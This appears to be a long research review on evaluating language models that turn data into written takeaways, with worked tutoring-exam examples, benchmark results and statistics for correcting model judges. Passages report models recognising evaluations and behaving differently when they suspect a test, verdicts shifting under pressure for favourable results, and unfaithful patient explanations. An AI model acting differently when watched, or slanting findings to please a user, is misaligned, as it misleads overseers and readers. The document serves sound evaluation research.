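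A model writing to parents is safest stating directly which group the result covers and where it stops applying. A parent could read "Tutored pupils passed more often" as a general rule, even though it is in the past tense. Adding "in one exam in our district" makes the sentence harder to misread, although the study didn't test wording this explicit.

### Direct tests are scarce

Few experiments give a model one result and compare the versions it writes for different readers. Okumura used academic and practical prompts, but most of the practical ones contained no data, so they don't provide this comparison.

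Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in *Who Are You Explaining To?*. They trained conventional software to predict diabetes and stroke, and used a standard method to calculate how much each characteristic, such as age or body mass index, raised or lowered a person's predicted risk. Language models then explained the same 208 predictions to patients, clinicians and data scientists.

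One approach used a single prompt that named the audience. In the full system, one agent planned the explanation, a second wrote it and a third checked it against a fixed record of the evidence. Another model then inferred from each explanation which way each characteristic had pushed the prediction. A score of 1 means every inferred direction matched the evidence.

| Audience | Single prompt | Full system |
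|---|---|---|
| Patients | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Clinicians | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Data scientists | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The full system's patient version was by far the least faithful, yet three model judges ranked it the best of all 14 versions for patients. Five laypeople who read examples gave it 4.2 out of 5 for being understandable, but they could not tell whether a direction was wrong. So asking readers whether an explanation is clear is a poor test of its accuracy.

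Some of the low score may come from vague wording instead of reversed directions, and Musicco and colleagues don't separate the two. The patient versions deliberately left out the characteristics' actual values, which gave the scoring model less information. But reversals did occur. The checking agent caught one in a draft where the writing agent had listed high blood pressure and gender among the reasons for a positive stroke prediction, although both had pushed the prediction the other way.

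The patient version also moved characteristics that a patient can change up the list by an average of 0.62 places, so body mass index might come before age. The researchers consider this reordering legitimate, and it does help the patient decide. But the text should explain the order, or patients may assume that the first item mattered most to the prediction.

Simple language by itself may do little harm. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) compared technical medical questions with plain-language versions, such as "womb cancer" for "uterine carcinosarcoma". With both versions, the models' answers agreed on the direction of the evidence about 76% of the time, and leading wording lowered this to about 72%. However, the experiment simplified the questions and did not test answers written for a particular reader.

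The model's selection of facts for a reader may matter more. Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, had two models summarise 200 Swiss court decisions from the viewpoint of a judge, a prosecutor or a lawyer for one side, or with no role. In criminal cases, summaries by OpenAI's o1 averaged 670 words when it wrote as a defence lawyer and 337 when it had no role. Yet the summaries for lawyers representing one side generally included fewer of the facts.

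The defence summaries included favourable facts only 1 to 4 percentage points more often than unfavourable ones, and the gap was slightly larger in the summaries written with no role. But when three people with Swiss legal training read summaries of ten cases, they judged all of o1's defence summaries favourable to the defence, compared with fewer than 20% of its prosecution summaries. Counting facts would therefore have missed most of the slant these readers noticed, which probably came from wording and emphasis.

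The prompts for these lawyers asked for supporting arguments and rebuttals, so the one-sidedness was appropriate. It would mislead only a reader who thought the summary was neutral.

A system can also drop facts before it writes the report. *Nomad* (2026) describes an automated research system that profiles the target reader and then keeps only the parts of each finding that suit that reader's interests. If a school board's profile mentioned costs and pass rates but not methods, this filter could remove the fact that pupils chose their own group, and the agent writing the report would have no caveat to include. One remedy would be to mark the four facts as required before the filtering starts.

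### Messages aimed at men and women

A model may also change its tone depending on the reader. In *Who Gets Which Message?*, Islam (2026) had GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 2.1 write 1,320 short messages for or against clean energy. Each prompt specified the reader's gender, age group and US region, along with a theme such as the economy.

Islam measured assertiveness in three ways: verbs that suggest control, commands, and the balance between words of certainty and hedges. The last of these is

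certainty = (certain words − hedges) ÷ (certain words + hedges)

"Will" and "must" count as certain words, and "might" and "could" count as hedges. The score runs from −1 (only hedges) to +1 (only certain words).

| Model | Messages to women | Messages to men |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.19 | −0.06 |
| Llama 3.3 | −0.32 | −0.18 |
| Mistral Large 2.1 | −0.26 | −0.14 |

All three models hedged more when writing to women than to men. The differences are small on a scale from −1 to +1, but too consistent to be due to chance. The other measures were less consistent. For example, Mistral gave women slightly more commands than men. Differences between age groups varied from model to model.

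The hedge count also includes "can", which often expresses confidence. A message to women containing "Together, we can power progress" got the lowest possible certainty score, though few readers would find it hesitant. So some of the gap may reflect a more encouraging style.

This evidence bears only indirectly on data reports, because the messages were meant to persuade, the models had no results to report, and all three models are now old. Nobody appears to have tested whether the same pattern affects the takeaways models write from data. If it does, mothers and fathers who ask about the same tutoring table could get different impressions of how certain the result is.

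### Models that take on a political identity

Some prompts specify a persona for the model as well as an audience. The persona could affect how the model interprets the data, not only how it words the result.

The most relevant experiment uses a table much like the tutoring one. It shows the number of cities where crime rose or fell, with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. As with tutoring, the right answer comes from comparing rates. The task comes from research on people, whose politics can influence how they read the numbers. In *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, Dash, Reymond and colleagues (2025) gave it to eight models with assigned personas. Models with a political persona were up to 90% more likely to read the evidence correctly when the right answer suited that persona's politics. Prompts designed to remove this bias mostly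 failed.

The 90% is a relative increase, and the largest one found. Accuracy could have risen from 10% to 19% or from 50% to 95%, so the figure doesn't show how often a typical model would misread the table.

In a later study, *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four political experiments on ten models and found that the models' responses didn't follow the human pattern. Both results can be right, because a persona may bias how a model reads a table even if the model imitates human partisans poorly. The later study's main tests gave the models no identity, and none of its tasks involved reading a data table. The main tests measured whether cues such as a party's endorsement changed the models' support for a policy or their ratings of arguments. A smaller check added demographic personas to one of the four experiments, and the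 models still didn't respond like people. Many models also declined to answer, and only three gave enough responses in all four experiments.

More recent work suggests that personas still cause problems in leading models. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) had five frontier models answer survey questions in character before and after reading balanced arguments. All five failed to change their views as people typically do, mostly on topics connected with the persona's identity. This test was also about opinions, so the handgun table remains the best evidence on reading data.

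"Write this for parents who support tutoring" describes a reader, while "You are a parent who supports tutoring" gives the model a point of view. The persona studies tested only the second kind of prompt, and nobody seems to have compared the two on the same table. For now, a team can have the model interpret the result without a persona, then ask for each audience's version separately. This won't guarantee accuracy, since the full system in the medical study also worked from fixed evidence and still did badly with patients, so someone should check each version against the four facts before sending it out.

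## Building tests that expose these failures

A district that wants a model to write its exam reports could look for an existing benchmark, but few of them test the claims that cause the most trouble. Gomm and colleagues reviewed 23 benchmarks for drawing insights from tables and found that they mostly cover descriptive claims. Many go no further than looking up values and calculating totals. Four include statistical inference as a goal, and only one, CausalReasoningBenchmark, asks for a genuine estimate of what an intervention would do. (The review leaves out specialised tests such as CausalPitfalls and CausalDS, so causal tests are a little less rare than this suggests.)

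In all but two of the benchmarks, more than half of the questions have several reasonable interpretations, yet usually only one answer counts as correct. Most benchmarks also word each question only one way, so they can't show whether a verdict depends on who is asking. A team will therefore usually need to build its own test.

### Listing the claims

The team can start by collecting requests from real users and listing the claims an answer would contain. For the district, these include the two pass rates, whether the gap would hold for other pupils, whether tutoring caused it, and whether to pay for more places. Before running any tests, the team writes down what evidence would justify "yes", "no" and "unclear" for each claim.

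A test can expose more failures if its questions are worded the way users would ask them. *SleuthBench* (Jia, Remond-Tiedrez et al., 2026) tested six recent models on the same tables with questions worded in the language of data science and in the language of business. On questions about how a table's columns affect an outcome, the models got 51% right with the data-science wording and 33% with the business wording. Like most users' questions, the business questions often left the model to work out which analysis to run.

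### Planting the correct answer

Real data rarely come with a known correct conclusion, so testers generate data with one built in, called planted-truth data. The district would need at least four datasets.

| Dataset | How the tester generates it | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Real effect | A lottery puts 800 pupils in each group, and tutoring raises the chance of passing from 54% to 62% | Tutoring raised the pass rate |
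| No effect | A lottery puts 20,000 pupils in each group, and tutoring changes nothing | Tutoring made no difference large enough to matter |
| Too little data | The same as the real effect, but with 200 pupils in each group | The evidence is unclear |
| Confounded effect | Each group has 800 pupils, strong pupils sign up more often, and tutoring changes nothing | The gap doesn't show that tutoring works |

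In the confounded dataset, strong pupils might pass 70% of the time and weak pupils 50%, with or without tutoring. If 75% of tutored pupils are strong, compared with 30% of the others, about 65% of tutored pupils and 56% of untutored pupils will pass. Tutoring causes none of this 9-point gap. Two versions of this dataset are useful, one with the pupils' earlier grades and one without. A model can use the grades to find that the gap disappears among similar pupils. The version without grades tests whether the model can suggest that explanation when the data doesn't show it.

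The correct verdict is the one the data support, which may differ from what the tester built into them. In the dataset with too little data, the tester gave tutoring a real effect, but 200 pupils in each group are too few to establish it. Even with 800 pupils in each group, about one in ten datasets with a true 8-point effect would by chance have a 95% interval that includes zero, so the tester has to check each dataset before using it.

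SleuthBench automates this check. One program edits a real public table, for example by making an outcome peak at a middle value of some column. A second program splits the rows into five equal groups by that column. It accepts the table only if a single group has the highest average outcome, that group contains the planted peak, and the outcome clearly rises and then falls. The software then calculates the correct answer. Changing the random seed produces new tables. The models found planted data-quality problems 84% of the time but planted effects only 42% of the time. Rates for planted effects ranged from 19% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 72% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

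However, some of the questions reveal that an effect exists, so these scores don't show how often a model would invent one. Measuring that requires tables with no planted effect. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), which compares statistical methods for auditing models, includes such versions of its data, and any finding in them is a false alarm. The district could make such a table by shuffling only the tutoring column in a copy of its own file, which would leave the grades, marks and missing values unchanged.

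A system that has to find its own data needs a larger test environment. Google's *SynthCorp* (2026) simulates a company's business events over time, records every change to its databases in a log, and derives the correct answers from that log.

### Changing one thing at a time

The next step is to make matched versions of each task, which are identical except for one feature:

- **Labels.** The column says "tutoring" in one version and "detention" in the other.
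- **Requested conclusion.** The user asks for evidence that tutoring works, or that it wastes money.
- **Audience.** The takeaway is for parents or for the school board.
- **Chart design.** The axis is normal or inverted.

In a label-swap test, the correct answer has to be the same under both labels. The two pass rates don't depend on whether the column is labeled "tutoring" or "detention", but the likely confounders do, so the test is fairer for the descriptive claim than for the explanation. Balani and Panda's design, which combined four data patterns with four requests, is a good template for testing the effect of the requested conclusion.

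The tester should compare the verdicts as well as the estimates. When Alizadeh and colleagues pressed Claude Code for favourable results, only its verdicts clearly changed.

Each kind of test has a blind spot.

| Test | Failure it catches | Failure it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Real effect | Refusing to state a conclusion that the data support | Reporting an effect in every dataset |
| No effect | Inventing an effect | Never reporting an effect |
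| Too little data | Treating a non-significant result as proof of no effect | Answering "unclear" to everything |
| Confounded effect | Presenting a correlation as a cause | Doubting every causal claim, even after a lottery |
| Label swap | A verdict that follows the names | A verdict that stays the same whatever the data |
| Requested conclusion | A verdict that follows the user's wishes | An error that appears under every request |
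| Audience | Facts or caveats that only some readers get | A caveat missing from every version |
| Chart design | A reading distorted by the axis or layout | A poor choice of which finding to report |
| Realistic session | Overlooking a problem during routine work | A rare failure, because long sessions cost too much to run often |
| Repeated runs | A verdict that changes by chance | An error that recurs in every run |

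A model that always reports an effect passes the first test and fails the next three, so the four datasets need to be used together.

### Putting the test inside ordinary work

A model may handle a short, tidy question better than the same question in the middle of a long task. In bluffbench, which is now nearly saturated, the model had one tool and usually no background instructions, and it was asked to describe a plot straight away. Couch and Altman point out that real coding agents work under instructions tens of thousands of tokens (short pieces of text) long and may interpret a plot hundreds of turns into a conversation. Bluffbench2 therefore uses a longer, messier session.

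Testers should also make an obvious version of each planted fault. Posit (2026) gained confidence in its marking of bluffbench2 because models succeeded with the more obvious faults. If a model seems to fail even the obvious version, the task or the marking may be flawed.

In a longer session the model may ask questions, so the test needs a way to answer them. Dutta, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Evaluation of Language Models for Data Analysis*, used another model to play the user. This simulated user had the code for the correct analysis but not the answer. If the model under test asked what counted as a "low-budget" film, the simulated user could look up the threshold in the code and reply that it was $1 million. It was designed to give such details only when asked, and not to correct a wrong analysis. In the tutoring test, a simulated official could confirm, if asked, that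 pupils chose their own group, but shouldn't volunteer this.

Dutta and colleagues took their 1,420 tasks from published analyses of real data. Experts checked 275 of them and found that about 7% needed correction. If the other tasks have a similar error rate, small differences between high-scoring models would mean little.

The tester then repeats each session from a fresh start. Gunsilius and colleagues note that a coding agent's choice of analysis can be replayed, unlike a human researcher's. Their method assumes that the prompt is set independently of the data, because a person who revises it in response to results adds their own selection to the agent's. Testers should likewise settle their prompts before they see any results.

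### How many outputs to collect

If a failure occurs in 5% of outputs, the chance that 30 outputs contain no example of it is 0.95^30, or about 21%. With 60 outputs, the chance falls to about 5%. To be equally sure of catching a failure that occurs in 1% of outputs, a team needs about 300. Balani and Panda collected 30 responses for each combination, so they could easily have seen no failures even where the true rate was 5%.

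This calculation assumes that the outputs are independent, as they would be if each came from a different table. Suppose instead that the failure occurs on 5% of tables, and in every run on those tables. A tester who runs six tables five times each still gets 30 outputs, but the chance of missing the failure is 0.95^6, or about 74%. Once each table has two runs, adding tables is therefore usually more useful than adding runs.

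In simulations, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that making a test longer doesn't reduce the variation due to prompt wording and the choice of model judge. A test with 1,000 tables and one prompt can therefore measure performance on that prompt precisely but still be a poor guide to how the system will perform when people use it. It is better to spread the tables over several wordings.

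A single comparison, such as parents against the school board, requires 960 outputs, because each of the four datasets has 60 tables and each table has two matched versions that are run twice.

### Separating real changes from noise

Run-to-run variation will make some verdicts differ between matched versions even if the change had no effect. Suppose the verdicts differ in 31 of 100 pairs written for two audiences, and in 12 of 100 pairs produced by running the same request twice. Only the excess of 19 points can be attributed to audience. If the pairs are independent, the 95% interval for the excess is about 8 to 30 points.

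One version may be more stable than the other, so the tester should rerun both and average their disagreement:

excess = disagreement between versions − (rerun disagreement of version A + rerun disagreement of version B) ÷ 2

*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) applied this formula to a model judge, GPT-4.1, that compared two models' answers to 500 requests. Yorke ran the judge with its usual instructions and with a shorter set that asked only for a verdict. The outcome (a win for either model, or a tie) differed between the two versions for 41.6% of requests. Rerunning the usual instructions changed 21.2% of outcomes, and rerunning the shorter set changed 5.6%. Subtracting the average of these two rates, 13.4%, from 41.6% gives an excess of 28.2 points.

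An average score can hide this instability. Rerunning the usual instructions changed those 21.2% of outcomes but moved the overall score by only about one point. Between two of the runs, 56 outcomes moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so the changes almost cancelled out. Similarly, a district that checked only the share of positive verdicts could miss that the verdicts on many individual reports had changed.

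But a small, consistent shift may barely raise the excess. For a yes-or-no verdict on one table, the expected excess is the square of the change in the probability of "yes". Suppose writing for parents raises the chance of the verdict "tutoring works" from 10% to 30% on every table. The two versions would disagree in 34% of pairs, and reruns of the same version would disagree in an average of 30%. The excess would be only 4 percentage points, even though positive verdicts had tripled. Testers should therefore report the share of each verdict alongside the excess.

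### Flip rates in investment advice

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, measured how often a decision flips when only a supposedly irrelevant detail changes:

flip rate = pairs with different decisions ÷ all pairs

Researchers wrote 3,000 pairs of short cases in ten fields, such as hiring, lending and finance, and tested eleven models on samples of them. The two cases in each pair differed in a person's identity, the credentials of a source, or the wording of a fact. In one finance example, both versions gave a company's revenue as $285 million and its growth as 28%. In one version, JP Morgan's top-rated analyst recommended the shares, and in the other, a retail investor's blog did. Changing the source changed a model's advice from "buy" to "hold".

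In the finance cases, 22.6% of decisions flipped when the credentials changed (95% interval 15.7% to 31.5%), and 20.4% flipped when the wording changed (13.9% to 28.9%). In 300 control pairs that differed only in punctuation or a synonym, about 5% flipped. The flip rates exceeded the control rate by roughly 18 points for credentials and 15 for wording.

The wording result is better evidence of a fault than the credentials result. A top-rated analyst's opinion may be slightly more informative to an investor than a blog, so some of the flips over credentials could be reasonable. But "5% of patients died" and "95% of patients survived" give the same information, so this kind of rewording should not change the decision.

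The finance results don't extend to the other fields. Averaged over all ten fields, the flip rates were 5.8% for credentials and 5.0% for wording, close to the 5% noise baseline. Without finance, they fall to 3.9% and 3.3%. A single baseline is also too crude, since Claude Opus 4.6 flipped only 1.3% of its decisions overall. Investment decisions may be closer calls that flip more often on any rerun, and a separate baseline for each field and model would show whether they do.

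Basu and Chakraborty also had the model sort the facts into fixed categories, such as "strong" fundamentals, and then used ordinary code to make the decision. This lowered the overall flip rate for seven of nine models. GPT-5.2's rose from 3.7% to 6.2%, probably because it categorised the facts inconsistently. In finance, about 10% of decisions still flipped.

### Data the model has seen

A model can give the right answer from memory if its training data included the test. Gomm and colleagues note that many benchmarks use Wikipedia tables, which are probably in the training data of nearly every language model. A simple control is to ask the same questions without providing the data. *DSGym* (2026) did this with three benchmarks. Performance fell by 87% on one, but by only about 41% and 44% on the other two, so models often answered correctly without the data.

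Fresh numbers prevent a model from recalling the answer, but it can still guess it from the subject. If the model reports that tutoring works when given no table, a correct answer on the real-effect dataset is little evidence that it used the data. The tester could add a dataset in which tutoring lowers the pass rate.

### Tests that look like tests

A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked twelve models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones. The models were asked directly, so the scores don't show how often a model would suspect a test unprompted, or act on the suspicion.

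*SayDo* (2026) provides some evidence from robot control. Models' written reasoning suggested that they suspected a test in 19% of hazardous tasks with a single request and 6% of those in which the model kept controlling the robot. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of the tasks where it seemed to suspect a test and 39% of the others. Suspicion may not have caused the difference, because more obvious hazards could both look more like tests and be easier to avoid. If suspicion has a similar effect on data analysis, models will write more careful takeaways in tests than in real use.

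Making sessions more realistic helps only partly. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) showed models a simulated session and a real one and asked which was more realistic. If the two were indistinguishable, models would pick the simulation half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked it 10% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 picked it 2% of the time. Repeatedly revising the simulated messages with feedback from the model under test raised these figures to 26% and 7%.

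The revised sessions also strayed further from the scenarios they were supposed to test, so a tester who makes a similar revision would have to check that the planted problem is still there. A team with records of real sessions can more simply put a planted-truth table into one of them.

### Data that are too clean

Invented tables lack the missing values and inconsistent formats of real ones unless someone adds them. *The Era by Eon Benchmark* (2026) generates the records of imaginary companies and uses a detector to search for signs that the records are artificial. Over 23 companies, the share of records flagged fell from 55.2% to zero, though another detector or a capable model might still recognize the records as artificial.

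Checking the planted pattern can also make a test too easy. SleuthBench discards tables in which the pattern is ambiguous, which makes marking reliable but removes a common problem in real data. The district could keep some ambiguous tables and make "unclear" the correct verdict for them.

### Tests that reward refusing to conclude

A test containing only doubtful cases, like Okumura's, has the opposite fault, because a model that never reached a conclusion would pass it. The dataset with the real effect is included to catch such a model. In that dataset, a lottery assigned the places and the interval excludes zero, so it would be wrong to conclude that "more research is needed."

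The two kinds of error need separate scores. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test on medical records, allows four verdicts: yes, no, too little data, and medically ambiguous. It calculates two rates:

over-commitment rate = firm verdicts on indeterminate cases ÷ all indeterminate cases

over-abstention rate = indeterminate verdicts on firm cases ÷ all firm cases

Suppose the district uses 60 tables of each type. The correct answer is a firm verdict for the 120 tables with a real effect or no effect, and "unclear" for the other 120. A model that always answers "unclear" would get half of the tables right, with an over-commitment rate of 0% and an over-abstention rate of 100%. If the test included only the 120 doubtful tables, the same model would score 100%.

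The model should also have to say what information is missing. Chang's test includes a case in which Alice presses a button and a light turns on, and the model has to judge whether the light would have stayed off if she hadn't. The correct answer is "conditional", because the light might already have been on or have had another cause, and the model has to identify this gap. In the tutoring test, a model that answers "unclear" should point to the small number of pupils in one dataset and, in another, to pupils having chosen their own group. A model that gave the same stock caveat for both would not have shown that it found either problem.

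## Scoring takeaways and checking the scorer

The district's comparison of parents and the school board would produce 960 free-text takeaways. To score one, a tester first splits it into claims, because a single sentence can combine a correct figure with a wrong conclusion.

### Scoring claim by claim

Ordinary code should check every number. The tester records which quantity each number is supposed to be, and the code recalculates it from the table. A person or a model judge then grades what code can't check:

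- **Statistical support.** Does the claim go further than the confidence interval allows?
- **Causal wording.** Does it credit tutoring with the difference?
- **Scope.** Does it cover pupils or exams that the data don't?
- **Tone.** Does the wording make the result sound better or worse than it is?
- **Omissions.** Does the takeaway leave out a fact that would change the reader's conclusion?

Suppose a model writes this about the tutoring table: "An impressive 62% of tutored pupils passed the exam, 10 points more than the 54% of untutored pupils who did. The difference is statistically significant. Tutoring improves results for pupils of every ability. The district should offer it to all pupils."

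| Claim | Check | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 62% of tutored pupils passed | 124 ÷ 200 = 62% | Correct, but "impressive" is a tone error |
| 54% of untutored pupils passed | 108 ÷ 200 = 54% | Correct |
| The gap is 10 points | 62 − 54 = 8 | Wrong |
| The difference is significant | p ≈ 0.10 | Wrong |
| Tutoring improves results | Pupils chose their own group | Unsupported |
| It does so at every level of ability | The table doesn't divide pupils by ability | Unsupported |
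| The district should offer it to all pupils | Depends on the causal claim and on costs | Unsupported |

Only two of the seven claims are correct. The takeaway also doesn't mention the uncertainty, that pupils chose their own group, or that the results come from one exam in one district. Omissions need a separate score because a takeaway with only the two correct claims would pass on every claim and still leave out the same three things.

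An average over claims can hide a serious error. A takeaway with 19 correct figures and the unsupported claim "tutoring works" would score 95%. Reporting each kind of error separately is safer, as ChartFI does for accuracy, coverage and prioritisation, and as Balani and Panda do for factual and tone shifts. If the district also wants one overall rate, it can count as bad any takeaway that contains a wrong or unsupported claim or omits a required fact.

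Some older automatic measures instead count how many words a text shares with a reference answer, and they miss most of these errors. Suppose the reference is "These results don't show that tutoring improves pass rates." The opposite claim, "These results show that tutoring improves pass rates", contains eight of its nine words. A correct answer, "We can't tell whether tutoring helped, because pupils signed up themselves", shares only the word "tutoring".

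### Statistical evidence for the courts

*Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (Komarla, 2026) applies a rubric of this kind to legal reports. California's Racial Justice Act of 2020 lets defendants challenge convictions with statistics on racial disparities, but many can't afford a statistician. Komarla's non-profit, Redo.io, has records on about 95,000 people in the state's prisons. Its software compares two ethnic groups using three standard methods, and GPT-5-mini turns the results into a report.

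People with at least advanced undergraduate training in statistics scored 30 reports from 0 to 1 on each rubric item. GPT-5-mini scored each of the same reports 15 times. The interval and sample-size rows below are for the odds ratio, one of the three methods. An odds ratio of 1 means no disparity.

| Rubric item | Model judge | People |
|---|---|---|
| States the confidence interval and explains whether it includes 1 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
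| Discusses the sample size and the balance between groups | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Explains the p-value | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Reconciles the three methods | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Explains the limits of the data | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Attributes disparities to systemic factors, not inherent criminality | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Overall | 0.71 | 0.76 |

The model judge and the human judges agreed that the reports were weakest on sample size. The reports often gave the number of people in each group without explaining what a small or unbalanced sample meant for the result.

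Similar average scores don't show that the model and human judges interpreted the reports the same way. In one published example, apparently about a single report, both gave 0.5 for reconciling the methods. But the model judge described the report's results as non-significant and the human judge described them as significant, so at least one of them had misread the report.

Consistent scores aren't necessarily accurate either. On the limits of the data, the model judge's average barely varied between reports, staying between 0.72 and 0.75, while the people's average was 0.94. Running the judge more often would reproduce the same gap without showing which scores were right.

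GPT-5-mini was also scoring its own writing. Komarla found no clear leniency, since the model scored most items lower than people did. That doesn't rule out favouritism, because the people may have scored generously. A better check would be to have GPT-5-mini score reports by several models, then compare its scores with people's for each model's reports.

GPT-5-mini's perfect score for attribution mainly shows that it followed instructions, because the prompt told it to attribute disparities to systemic factors. Rejecting "inherent criminality" as an explanation is right, but prison records that lack details of charging and plea bargaining can't establish a systemic cause either. A rubric for causal caution would have to penalise both claims.

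### What model judges get wrong

People can't read thousands of takeaways, so most large evaluations depend on a model judge. The judge should at least apply the criterion it receives. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested this with medical conversations and criteria written by clinicians. Reversing the criterion should have reversed the verdict, but the judge changed its verdict in only 16.8% of pairs for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. When the researchers reversed the answer instead, the judge changed its verdict in 37.7% of pairs.

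The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small and outdated model, so these rates are weak evidence about current judges. Another small model wrote the reversed versions, and some may not have been exact opposites. The test takes little effort, and a team can run it on its own judge before trusting any scores.

A judge can also contradict itself when a question is reworded. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, using matched pairs of positively and negatively worded prompts. For the tutoring takeaways, a tester could ask "Is this claim supported?" and, in a separate conversation, "Is this claim unsupported?" If the judge answers yes to both, its verdict on the claim isn't stable.

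Less drastic rewording also matters. *JudgeSense* (2026) compared 25 judges' agreement across reworded requests with their agreement when the same request was repeated. Rewording lowered agreement on all four tasks, by 0.181 on the task that used an ordered scale and by at most 0.057 on the others. This is a reason to prefer yes-or-no questions about single claims to a mark out of ten. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a different prompt template changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, but 20 cases are too few to give a precise rate.

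The most worrying bias in scoring takeaways is against hedges. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added phrases expressing doubt to answers whose correctness was already known. A Llama 3 judge accepted 91.4% of GPT-4's correct answers to factual questions before the phrases were added, but only 53.6% afterwards. A judge with this bias would penalise the caution needed in describing the tutoring table. Llama 3 is an old model, and *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker* (Datta and Baitalik, 2026) has since introduced a larger test of the problem, with 5,120 items in several languages. A team can check its own judge by adding a justified hedge to some takeaways and seeing whether the scores fall.

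**Misleading charts.** A judge that reads charts well may still be poor at criticising them. Seto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs have Visualization Literacy* that Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash read ordinary charts better than people did. They then asked the models to list any misleading elements in 2,855 misleading charts and 285 corrected ones, without hinting at what might be wrong.

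The models often named the wrong fault. They also reported faults in the corrected charts. Claude reported 250, GPT-5.2 418 and Gemini 625, or about 0.9 to 2.2 per chart. Some of these may be matters of taste, since the most common complaint overall was that something was too small. The study had no human comparison. Still, a team that used such a judge to screen dashboards would spend much of its time on false alarms.

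**Misleading passages.** *BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026) tested whether models can find the parts of a news article likely to bias a reader. Two trained annotators marked 50 articles for nine kinds of trigger, such as an expert's credentials used in place of evidence. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, did the same task after seeing ten annotated articles. The table gives their F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

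| Task | Models | One annotator against the other |
|---|---|---|
| Say which triggers an article contains | 0.64–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Locate the triggers in the text | 0.17–0.22 | 0.50 |

The models relied on surface cues. They reported misplaced trust in authority in an average of 30 articles, compared with 19 in the agreed annotations. All six gave this label to a sentence that only cited a public health agency as the source of a fact. A judge of data takeaways could make the same mistake with causal wording.

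The models had only one-line definitions, while the annotators had a full codebook, so better instructions might narrow the gap. Either way, a judge should quote the words it flags. At least 95% of each model's quotations matched the article exactly, so the models rarely invented text. Their errors came from choosing the wrong passages, which a person can spot quickly when the judge quotes them.

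### Correcting for the judge's errors

Even a good judge's raw scores give the wrong error rate. Two numbers describe its mistakes: sensitivity, the share of bad takeaways it flags, and specificity, the share of good ones it passes. If both are known, the true rate follows from a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend for model judges:

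true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the district's judge catches 90% of bad takeaways, passes 95% of good ones and flags 14% overall:

(0.14 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.09 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 10.6%

Of 1,000 takeaways, about 106 are bad. The judge flags 95 of them and misses 11. It also wrongly flags 45 of the 894 good ones, so about a third of its 140 flags are wrong. The formula corrects the overall rate but can't show which flags are wrong, so a person still has to check any takeaway the district wants to reject.

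With this judge, the raw rate is too high when fewer than a third of takeaways are bad and too low when more than a third are.

The correction becomes unstable when the judge is poor, because its denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, approaches zero. It can also mislead when a team measures a judge's accuracy on one model's output and reuses the figures for another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions. For one judge, the denominator was 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. Reusing one set of figures for both models on these questions produced a confident result in favour of the wrong model.

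The same could happen with two audiences. Suppose 10.6% of takeaways are bad in both the parents' and the board's versions, but the judge passes only 90% of the good ones written for parents, compared with 95% of the good ones written for the board. It would flag 18.5% of the parents' versions. If the district corrected that figure using the board's 95%, it would get a rate of about 16%, and the model would seem to make more mistakes when writing for parents. The district therefore needs human labels for both versions.

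### How many human labels

Sensitivity is hard to measure when bad takeaways are rare. A random sample of 200 takeaways would include only about 21 bad ones. If the judge flagged 19 of them, its estimated sensitivity would be 90%, with a 95% interval from 71% to 97%. Narrowing the interval to between 83% and 94% would take about 100 bad takeaways, which means labelling a random sample of more than 900.

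The corrected rate needs fewer labels than that. In one example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 were enough for an interval narrower than 10 percentage points. Their interval allows for uncertainty in both the judge's flag rate and its measured accuracy. They also suggest labelling about ten good and ten bad items first, then using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels between good and bad items. For the district's judge, most of the uncertainty comes from false alarms, so extra labels on good takeaways help more. With 1,000 scored takeaways and 200 labels, an even split gives an interval of about 5% to 16%, while labelling 150 good and 50 bad takeaways gives about 6% to 15%.

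That is no better than leaving out the judge. If people labelled 200 random takeaways and found 21 bad ones, the interval from their labels alone would be 7% to 16%.

Another method, prediction-powered inference, makes better use of the same labels. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends it and provides free software called evalstats. It starts from the human labels and uses the judge to adjust for an unrepresentative sample:

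corrected rate = human rate in the sample + weight × (judge's rate overall − judge's rate in the sample)

If the judge flags 16% of the labelled takeaways but 14% of all of them, the sample probably contains more bad takeaways than usual, so the method lowers the estimate. The weight is larger when the judge agrees closely with people. Arawjo also gives a formula for what the judge is worth:

equivalent human labels = labels ÷ (1 − ρ² × (1 − labels ÷ all items))

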